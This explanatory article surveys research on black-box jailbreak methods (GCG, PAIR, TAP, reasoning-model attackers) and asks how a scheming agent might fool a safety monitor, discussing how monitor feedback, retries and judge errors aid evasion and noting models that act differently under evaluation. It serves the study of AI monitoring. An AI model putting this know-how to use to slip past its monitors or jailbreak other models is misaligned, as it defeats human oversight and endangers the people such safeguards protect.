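# Can language-model agents craft attacks that fool a monitor without gradient access?

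## What is an attack without gradient access, and why does it matter for monitoring?

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model behave wrongly. An attacker who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute gradients, which show how changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search for an input that works. An attacker without gradient access can only send the model text and see what it returns. Security researchers call the first kind of attack white-box and the second black-box.

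The difference matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools, because developers now often use one model to check another's work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before each tool call runs, a separate classifier checks it for destructive steps such as deleting files in bulk, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and that the agent then looks for another approach.

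A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags what looks harmful. An agent normally has no access to its monitor's weights, so it cannot compute gradients through the monitor. To evade the monitor, it would have to use the text and actions that the monitor reads. Much of the evidence on how well language models can do this comes from experiments in which one language model attacks another, usually a chatbot rather than a monitor.

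### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and evasion

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. Suppose a homework site tells its chatbot to discuss essays but never write them. If a pupil asks for a play in which a character reads a finished essay aloud, and the chatbot writes it, the pupil has jailbroken the chatbot.

In a prompt injection, the hostile text sits in material that the model reads. A recipe page might carry an invisible line asking any AI reader to recommend the author's cookbook. An assistant that summarises the recipe and then recommends the book has followed an instruction it should have ignored. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same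 channel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user works against the model's designer.

These terms only partly fit attacks on a monitor. If an agent leaves a note in its work telling the monitor that everything is in order, and the monitor obeys, that is a prompt injection. If the agent instead words a forbidden action so that it looks routine, the better term is "evasion", which researchers earlier used for spam that slips past a filter. Evasion without gradients happens outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with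 no sign of mathematical optimisation. The attacks had not fully succeeded, since uncertain pages went to human analysts, but these crude changes were enough to make the detector uncertain.

The attacker of most concern here is a scheming agent, which is an AI agent that pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. A harmless example would be an agent that is told to delete duplicate photographs but keeps every picture of a cat in a hidden folder and reports the job as done.

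### Judges and success rates

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test goals for which an attack works. If the pupil's trick gets essays on 20 of 50 topics, its success rate is 40%. This rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as an essay and how many tries the pupil had.

A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a model or a simple rule that takes a request and a reply and returns success or failure. Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a list of about thirty phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and counted any reply containing none of them as a successful attack, even if the reply was irrelevant to the request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six judges with the majority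 view of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. A phrase-matching rule counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but still wrongly passed 16% of the failed attacks. The team chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which wrongly passed only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

Errors of this size can create differences that do not exist. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

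$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. They give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, one system appears to fall to 60% of attacks and the other to 46%.

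The number of tries can matter even more. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and a gradient-based rival 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 replies per goal to choose from and the rival had one. They also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model with a reputation for caution, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the goals, though many of the requests were fairly mild and an earlier study had found that the model complied with 31% of them at the first attempt. A success rate based on hundreds of tries with no penalty for failure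 is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will succeed if it may get only one.

### What a gradient gives an attacker

The standard historical example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took a request that a chatbot would refuse, left its wording alone, and searched for a string of 20 tokens to put after it. (Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads text.) The aim of the search was narrow. The string had only to make the model likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement that repeated the request, because a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. For an input x and a wanted opening y, GCG minimises the loss

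$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

which is small when the model gives the wanted opening a high probability.

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token string allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all would take 640,000 model runs per step. With the gradient, GCG can estimate at once how every swap would change the loss. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss is linear near the current string, so GCG uses it only to shortlist 256 candidate tokens at each position. It then draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap that lowers the loss most. It repeats this process for 500 steps.

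GCG made Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, output an exact harmful string for 88% of the test goals, and made Llama-2-7B-Chat do so for 57%. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements just there, reached only 25% and 3%. The successful attack strings tend to look like jumbles of word fragments and punctuation that no person would write.

Chao and colleagues report 256,000 queries per goal for GCG (512 × 500), compared with at most 90 for PAIR. PAIR and the related TAP are black-box methods in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another in ordinary language. The two query counts are not quite comparable, because GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where they use computing time but nobody sees them, while PAIR's go to the target itself, whose owner could notice them.

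Gradients also help an attacker less with text than with images. They were highly effective against image classifiers, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but words can't be changed in such small steps. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly. In *Claudini* (2026), however, language-model agents with white-box access wrote and tested new attack algorithms in a loop without human help. They attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that resembles a monitor because it classifies content for safety. Their algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of unseen test requests, while existing algorithms succeeded on at most 50%. So part of the unreliability came from the algorithms people had been using, and hiding a monitor's weights does deprive an attacker of something valuable.

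An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still compute gradients on a different model and hope that the attack transfers. Zou and colleagues used a gradient-based search called GCG to optimise strings on small open models, and tried them on commercial ones. At least one of several strings worked for 86.6% of goals against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were most vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the strings became too closely fitted to the open models. Chao and colleagues, using a later version of GPT-4 and a different judge, found that only 4% of the GCG attacks that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4.

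### From full internals to silence

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full internals, outputs with scores, and final outputs alone. Their lowest level covers both a paragraph of text and a bare label such as "unsafe". For monitoring, it helps to separate those two cases and to add a third in which nothing comes back. The table uses the example of an agent that submits a draft action, such as moving a shared folder, to a monitor.

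| Access | What the agent learns about its draft | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Everything, including gradients | Calculate which changes would help before trying any |
| Output scores | "Suspicion 0.84" | Keep any edit that lowers the number, even if the draft still fails |
| Output text only | A sentence explaining the objection | Rewrite to meet the objection |
| A single flag | "Blocked" | Try something else, with no sign of whether it is getting closer |
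| No reply | Nothing | Guess, or practise on another model |

Scores are very useful because an attacker can alter the input slightly, see how the score changes, and gradually estimate the gradient it cannot compute. This is harder with labels alone, but still possible in some fields. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that take random steps along the boundary between two labels, and they report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need under 1,000 queries. Much of that work concerns images, and an agent in the middle of a task is unlikely to get 1,000 attempts without consequences.

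An agent learns at most one bit from seeing whether a monitor flagged an action. Ten such results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and far fewer if nearly all of them are the same. If the monitor only logs its flags for a person to read later, the action goes ahead whether or not it was flagged, so the agent learns nothing from seeing it go ahead.

An attacker's prior knowledge is distinct from the feedback it receives during an attack. The NIST taxonomy calls attacks with partial knowledge grey-box, for instance when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. An agent might know which company's model its monitor runs on, or have seen descriptions of similar monitors in its training data. Such knowledge can make up for missing feedback. Researchers once got past the email filter of the security firm Proofpoint by training an imitation of it, studying the imitation,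 and applying what they learned to the real filter.

### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Discussions of scheming agents often conflate whether a model can craft attacks of this kind, whether it would, and whether its situation would allow it to.

Most published experiments measure how well a model can attack when people ask it to and give it a good deal of help. In PAIR, for example, the researchers give the attacker model a goal, instructions in persuasion with worked examples, a judge that scores every attempt, and dozens of tries. A high success rate under those conditions is not evidence that the model would attack unasked. A low rate doesn't always mean low ability, because a skilled model that refuses to write jailbreaks will also score badly.

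Inclination is much harder to measure. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, calls AI systems misaligned when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. The inclination need not be malicious. Anthropic attributes a set of incidents with its own agents to overeagerness, with the model taking initiative in ways the user had not intended.

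An agent's opportunity to fool a monitor depends on design choices: how much the monitor reveals, how many attempts the agent gets, and what happens after a failed attempt. In Claude Code, a blocked agent keeps working and looks for another way. This is sensible for a helpful assistant, but each block also gives the agent feedback and another attempt. An equally skilled attacker would have far less opportunity in a system that stopped the agent at the first flag and called a person.

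## How do PAIR and TAP find jailbreaks by trial and error?

PAIR and TAP both appeared in 2023, and their developers revised them in 2024. Both were built to break models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which have long been superseded, so the original success rates are out of date. Researchers still use the two algorithms as standard baselines and have run them against models from 2026, with much less success.

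### PAIR's loop

Chao and colleagues state the attacker's problem in one line:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \text{ where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

P is the prompt, R is the reply, and q_T(P) is the distribution of the target T's replies to P. The tilde means that R is drawn at random from this distribution, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and an attack counts as successful whenever JUDGE returns 1.

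PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, looks for such a prompt in a loop:

1. The attacker model, which has the goal in its instructions, writes a candidate prompt.
2. The program sends the prompt to the target and collects the reply.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply.
4. If the score is 0, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

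On the homework site whose chatbot must not write essays, the attacker might ask for a model essay, read the refusal, note that the word "essay" seems to be the problem, and ask for a play instead. Each prompt starts a fresh conversation, so the chatbot can't become more cautious after repeated attempts by the same user. A monitor that keeps a record of an agent's earlier actions would not have this limitation.

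The attacker's instructions recommend one of three approaches (role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority) and include worked examples that explain why each might succeed. The attacker must also write a short assessment of what went wrong with its last prompt before it writes a new one.

PAIR runs several of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. With N streams of at most K steps each, it sends at most N × K queries per goal. Chao and colleagues chose 30 streams of 3 steps, which gives the limit of 90 queries.

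### Results on the models of 2023

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as attacker and Llama Guard as judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2, 3% against an early Claude model and 0% against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues attribute these low figures to extensive safety training.

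PAIR's successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 23.7 against GPT-4. Those averages leave out the goals on which PAIR failed, each of which used all 90 queries. With the failures included, PAIR used about 22 queries per jailbreak for Vicuna, about 120 for GPT-4, and more than 2,000 for Llama-2. An attacker that doesn't know in advance which goals will work should expect to need these larger numbers of queries.

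A PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, without any specialised hardware. GCG, the gradient-based search, needed 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of graphics memory. PAIR also had a higher success rate on Vicuna in this experiment, 88% against GCG's 56%. But on a different set of 50 requests, GCG jailbroke Llama-2 on 54% and PAIR on 10%, so gradient access can still help.

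### Refinement or repeated sampling?

Chao and colleagues write that PAIR depends critically on the exchange between attacker and target. Their ablations (experiments that remove or change one component) only partly support this. When they let the streams run to 12 steps, successes came most often on the first or second query, and further steps brought diminishing returns. Beyond 50 steps the results got worse because the attacker started repeating itself. They therefore chose to run many short streams.

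The attacker writes the first prompt in a stream without feedback, using only its existing knowledge of jailbreaks and the examples in its instructions. When it writes the second, it also has one refusal to work from.

One possible reason is that the attacker learns too little from each failure. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, argue that the yes-or-no verdict used by methods like PAIR hampers the search because it carries little information about the steps in between. Their method compares prompts by the same kind of loss that GCG minimises, but without computing gradients, and kept finding new jailbreaks as the number of steps grew. However, calculating the loss requires a model's output probabilities, which an attacker that sees only the target's text does not have.

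Feedback may still be useful despite PAIR's diminishing returns. PAIR succeeds on easy goals early, so the goals that remain at step four are the hard ones, and the success rate per step would drop even if every revision improved on the last. A cleaner test, which Chao and colleagues did not run, would give the same attacker the same number of queries but hide the replies.

Against Vicuna, removing the worked examples lowered PAIR's success from 93% to 76%, and removing the written assessment lowered it to 87%. The same default set-up had scored 88% in the main experiment, so the six-point drop from removing the assessment may be noise, but the examples probably helped. Role-play alone found 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for the three approaches together. As the attacker, GPT-3.5 reached only 69%, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's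 safety training interfered.

On this evidence, PAIR mostly draws many samples from an attacker model that can already use some jailbreak techniques, and revises them a little. An attack that works on the first attempt needs no feedback, so hiding the monitor's verdicts would not prevent it. But PAIR's scores depend on as many as 30 separate first attempts per goal. An agent using the same method would also have to send its failed attempts past the monitor, which would give the monitor more chances to catch it.

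### TAP's branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, kept PAIR's loop but changed how it uses queries. They had noticed that PAIR wasted queries in two ways. First, its streams all begin from the same conversation, so many of the opening prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Second, most of the attacker's prompts were off topic, meaning they asked for something other than the goal. After one off-topic prompt, the next was more likely to be off topic too.

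TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, grows a tree of prompts in rounds:

1. **Branch.** For each prompt still in play, the attacker writes four revisions.
2. **Prune by topic.** A second model, the evaluator, discards revisions that no longer ask for what the goal asks.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
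4. **Prune by score.** TAP keeps the ten best prompts and starts the next round, up to ten rounds in all.

On the homework site, the topic check would remove a prompt asking for tips on essay structure, because even a full answer would not be an essay. TAP runs this check before sending prompts to the target, so a discarded prompt uses no query. TAP can send up to 400 queries per goal (4 × 10 × 10), but it averaged fewer than 30 on most targets. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

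Mehrotra and colleagues compared the methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker for both. They counted successes twice, first with GPT-4 as judge and then by reading the replies themselves without knowing which method had produced them.

| Target | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by people | TAP, judged by GPT-4 | TAP, judged by people | Mean queries, PAIR and TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
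| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 82% | 98% | 84% | 14.7 and 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 60.0 and 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 68% | 76% | 80% | 37.7 and 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 74% | 39.6 and 28.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 58% | 84% | 76% | 47.1 and 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 62% | 94% | 88% | 40.3 and 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 22% | 60% | 42% | 55.0 and 116.2 |

These query counts include failed attempts, unlike PAIR's original counts. (The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR against GPT-4, but its results table lists that figure for GPT-3.5.) TAP usually had a higher success rate than PAIR and used fewer queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate was also higher, but it used twice as many queries as PAIR.

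Mehrotra and colleagues tested the contributions of branching and pruning separately in two ablations on GPT-4-Turbo. When the attacker wrote only one revision per prompt, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per goal to make up for its smaller size. When they switched off the topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They explain that success fell because off-topic prompts can take all ten places at the end of a round, leaving no room for useful ones.

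TAP's evaluator normally gives scores from 1 to 10. In a smaller experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues allowed it only two scores, and TAP succeeded 86% of the time instead of 84%, with almost the same number of queries. Every prompt that has not yet succeeded then has the same score, so TAP must choose among them arbitrarily. This means its advantage on this target must have come from writing more varied prompts and keeping them on topic, not from picking out the most promising failures. The attacker could still read the replies in full, which may have helped. A graded suspicion score from a monitor may therefore help this kind of attacker less than it helps a method that estimates gradients.

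TAP does not always beat PAIR. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, found the reverse on two small open models. PAIR drew very harmful replies from both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while under TAP the harmfulness of Gemma-2B's replies stayed close to baseline in most categories.

### Tests against defences

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR's prompts against two defences. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and follows the majority of the resulting replies. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as GCG's strings of word fragments.

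SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. The perplexity filter lowered it only to 81% on Vicuna and 40% on GPT-4, though on GPT-3.5 it cut success from 51% to 17%. GCG's success on Vicuna fell further, from 56% to 5% under SmoothLLM and to 3% under the filter. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so a filter for strange text has little to catch.

In these tests, PAIR found its prompts on an undefended model, and the team then submitted the same prompts to the defended one, so PAIR got no feedback from the defence. An adaptive attacker, which runs its loop against the defended system itself, might have done better. But these non-adaptive figures are more relevant to an agent that practises elsewhere and then gets one chance.

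Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP adaptively against targets protected by Llama Guard, which read the prompt and the reply and replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4, 80% against GPT-4-Turbo and 44% against Claude 3 Opus. PAIR succeeded on 39%, 22% and 48%, respectively. Against GPT-4o, adding Llama Guard didn't lower TAP's success rate but raised its average number of queries from 16 to 50.

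This is the closest either study comes to attacking a monitor, but TAP's results are less alarming than they look. Llama Guard was a weak filter, missing 47% of real jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges. TAP could also keep trying after every block without penalty. An attack counted as a success when Llama Guard judged a reply safe and GPT-4 judged the same reply a complete jailbreak, so one of them must have been wrong, and it was not always Llama Guard. Some success rates were higher with the filter than without it (84% against 76% on GPT-3.5), which suggests that chance alone can move these figures by several points.

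### How judge errors enter the results

In PAIR and TAP, the judge's verdict determines both when the search stops and, in the headline figures, whether it succeeded. If the judge misses a real jailbreak, the search continues and may find another, but a harmless reply wrongly marked as a jailbreak ends the search and is counted as a success. The chance of such a false success grows with the number of queries.

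Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they believed that it had the lowest rate of false successes among their six candidates. Their own figures do not quite bear this out:

| Judge | Failed attacks wrongly accepted | Real jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7% | 51% |
| Phrase matching | 23% | 16% |
| BERT, a small trained classifier | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from the Trojan Detection Challenge | 11% | 30% |
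| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% |

BERT wrongly accepted fewer failures, though it missed so many jailbreaks that it would have been a poor choice anyway.

Llama Guard's mistakes in accepting failed replies are not random, as the Claude 2 results show. PAIR sent Claude 2 9,000 queries, and Llama Guard accepted none of the replies. If it wrongly accepted a random 7% of failed replies, even 90 failures in a row would almost certainly include at least one false success. A flat refusal is easy to recognise, so the mistakes presumably cluster on replies that half comply or that discuss the topic harmlessly. The 7% figure, which comes from 100 examples, therefore can't be used to work out how much of PAIR's 48% success rate on GPT-4 was real.

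TAP depends even more on a good evaluator. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator often judged failed attempts to be successful, so the search stopped too early, after 4.4 queries on average. With Llama Guard as the evaluator, the success rate was 26%. Searching helps an attacker little if it can't tell whether it has succeeded. An agent that rehearsed an evasion privately would have the same problem, because it would need to predict reliably what the real monitor accepts.

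The gap between the two methods also narrowed when people judged the results, though TAP stayed ahead on every target. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP led PAIR by 30 percentage points when GPT-4 was the judge and by 14 when people were. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrongly counted 13% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed no real ones. The claim that it missed none is hard to reconcile with PAIR's results on GPT-4-Turbo, where people found more successes than GPT-4 had (58% against 44%).

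More recent audits report worse results for automatic judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, including PAIR. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was difficult because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, and judges would do better on ordinary refusals. However, replies marked as harmful are the ones that end a search and raise the success rate.

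In the same audit, human labellers did not judge later replies to be more harmful than earlier ones. This only loosely fits the view of these methods as samplers, because the selection had removed most refusals, so we can't tell from the labels whether later prompts get past refusals more often.

The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models appears easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. In tests with small models, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

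An attacker can also fool the judge directly. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier recognised 97% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models recognised between 6% and 65%. Adding innocent framing around a harmful reply, without changing the harmful text, flipped the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough to do it. A judge does much the same job as a monitor, so this result is more relevant to monitoring than most jailbreak figures.

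Even a correct verdict that the target complied leaves open whether the answer was any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse mathematics, for example by instruction or by further training, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

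$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak worked. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. For PAIR, the tax reached 91% on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 70B, and TAP also caused large losses. Both methods change the request to disguise it, and those changes can spoil the task. Some other jailbreaks barely reduce accuracy, so the loss is not an inevitable result of safety training. An agent that disguises a forbidden action would face the same trade-off, since the disguised action still has to achieve the agent's goal.

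### Results on models from 2026

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR and TAP against recent Anthropic models, using thousands of harmful requests and attacker models without safety training. An automatic scorer guided each search. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

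By this standard, PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7% of those to Claude Fable 5, although the Fable 5 run covered only about half of the subcategories. TAP reached 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on the later Fable 5.1. Successes usually came within the first one or two steps, as they had in 2023.

The panel upheld only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8. If the scorer inside the loop had been the final judge, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49%, almost the same as its original result on GPT-4. The panel may be too strict, since one member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled only 20% of the reviewed replies harmful, while the others labeled 58% to 67% harmful. But even a much more lenient count would be well below 49%.

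Of TAP's apparent successes against Opus 4.8, 54% proved real, a higher share than PAIR's. This is probably partly because PAIR could send up to 96 queries per request in this study, and TAP only about a quarter as many, so PAIR had more chances to get a reply that was wrongly scored as a success. TAP's topic check may also have removed prompts that would have drawn harmless answers.

Franco also tried a single persuasive rewrite of each request, with no feedback and no search. This worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, where TAP worked on 5.0%, and on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, where TAP worked on 8.8%. So trial and error raised the success rate about twelvefold on Fable 5 but only slightly on Fable 5.1. Part of this difference may be because Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1.

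TAP did worse on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 in large part because fewer of its attempts got any reply (56% compared with 91%). Among attempts that got a reply, its success rates on the two models were similar, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

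## Can a model work out attacks by its own reasoning?

In PAIR and TAP, a fixed program decides how many prompts to try, which failures to keep and when to start again. A reasoning model may need less help from such a program. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and whoever the model is talking to normally doesn't see those steps. So the model can plan an attack in private, send a message, read the reply and change its plan.

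In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models this task and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. The rate is so high mainly because of how they counted successes.

### Four attackers and nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts) with one of 70 harmful requests as its goal. It then had ten turns to get a target model to answer the request, without human intervention. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. PAIR starts afresh with every prompt, but these targets saw the whole conversation so far, so the attackers could open with harmless talk and escalate slowly.

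This produced 2,520 conversations (4 × 9 × 70) and 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, the score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

The 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a 5 at least once, from any target, under any attacker, at any turn. Each request had 360 chances to succeed (4 attackers × 9 targets × 10 turns).

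The results for each attacker are more informative, although they still pool all nine targets:

| Attacker | Requests with at least one top score | Average score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The targets differed even more. With the four attackers pooled, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43%, o4-mini to 34.29% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, which is two requests out of 70. Individual replies seldom scored a 5, with shares ranging from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These shares understate the attackers' skill, though, because the early turns of a conversation often ask for nothing harmful.

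Qwen3 often failed because it explained its tactics to the target or listed its upcoming questions, despite instructions to keep them hidden, and the target then refused. At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. These failures had little to do with how persuasive it was, and a scheming agent with the same habits would be easy to catch.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they gave the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 complied most often, with top-scoring replies to three requests (4.28%). This rate is not fully comparable with its 90% under attack, because each target had one chance to comply with each request in the control and 40 in the experiment (four attackers, ten turns each).

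The second control was a fairer test. It used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, with the same system prompt and ten turns, on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies scored a 5. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. But they tested only one attacker without it, and that attacker's average score (0.885) was higher than Qwen3's with reasoning (0.55). Reasoning probably helped the other three reasoning attackers, but it clearly wasn't enough for Qwen3.

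The scoring is fairly reliable. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the judges' averages (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, only top-scoring replies count toward the success rate, and a random sample of 100 would contain only a handful of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker, a target and a judge in the study.

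### How independent were the attackers?

The attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues describe as fully autonomous ran their conversations without human help, but they were much less autonomous in their choice of tactics. Their system prompt, included in the 2025 preprint of the same title (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), lists eight persuasion strategies, a plan for gradual escalation and advice on handling refusals. The researchers had refined this prompt through extensive pretesting. When they cut it down to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed.

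The attackers mostly used tactics that the prompt suggested, including flattery or rapport (84.75% of cases), an educational or research setting (68.56%) and a hypothetical scenario (65.67%). They also used dense technical jargon in 44.42% of cases, though the prompt didn't suggest it. Other researchers have found that such jargon can get past safety filters. Hagendorff and colleagues think the attackers found this tactic by accident, and saw little additional creativity.

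The attackers also had feedback throughout, since they read each reply in full before writing the next message, but they did badly against a defence they had not been prepared for. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message that reached the targets, telling them to refuse firmly if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 replies scored a 5, and its average score fell from 1.84 to 0.86. The researchers did not measure how much the reminder would hurt ordinary users. A better attacker, or one with more turns, might have found a way round it, but R1 rarely did in ten turns.

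Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, gave their attackers more freedom. In this study from the company Scale AI, an attacker works in cycles. It plans, holds a conversation of several turns with the target, and then reads a judge's verdict and reasons before it drafts improvements. The record of each failed cycle stays in its context. At first the attacker chooses its own strategy. If it has not succeeded after ten cycles, the program gives it up to eight strategies written by experienced human red teamers, one after another, with up to ten cycles for each. (Red teamers attack a system in order to test it.)

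Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually succeeded against GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 harmful requests. OpenAI's o3 was the best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, and succeeded on 60.5%. Both figures include successes that came only after the human strategies were introduced, which helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models improved faster from cycle to cycle than other models.

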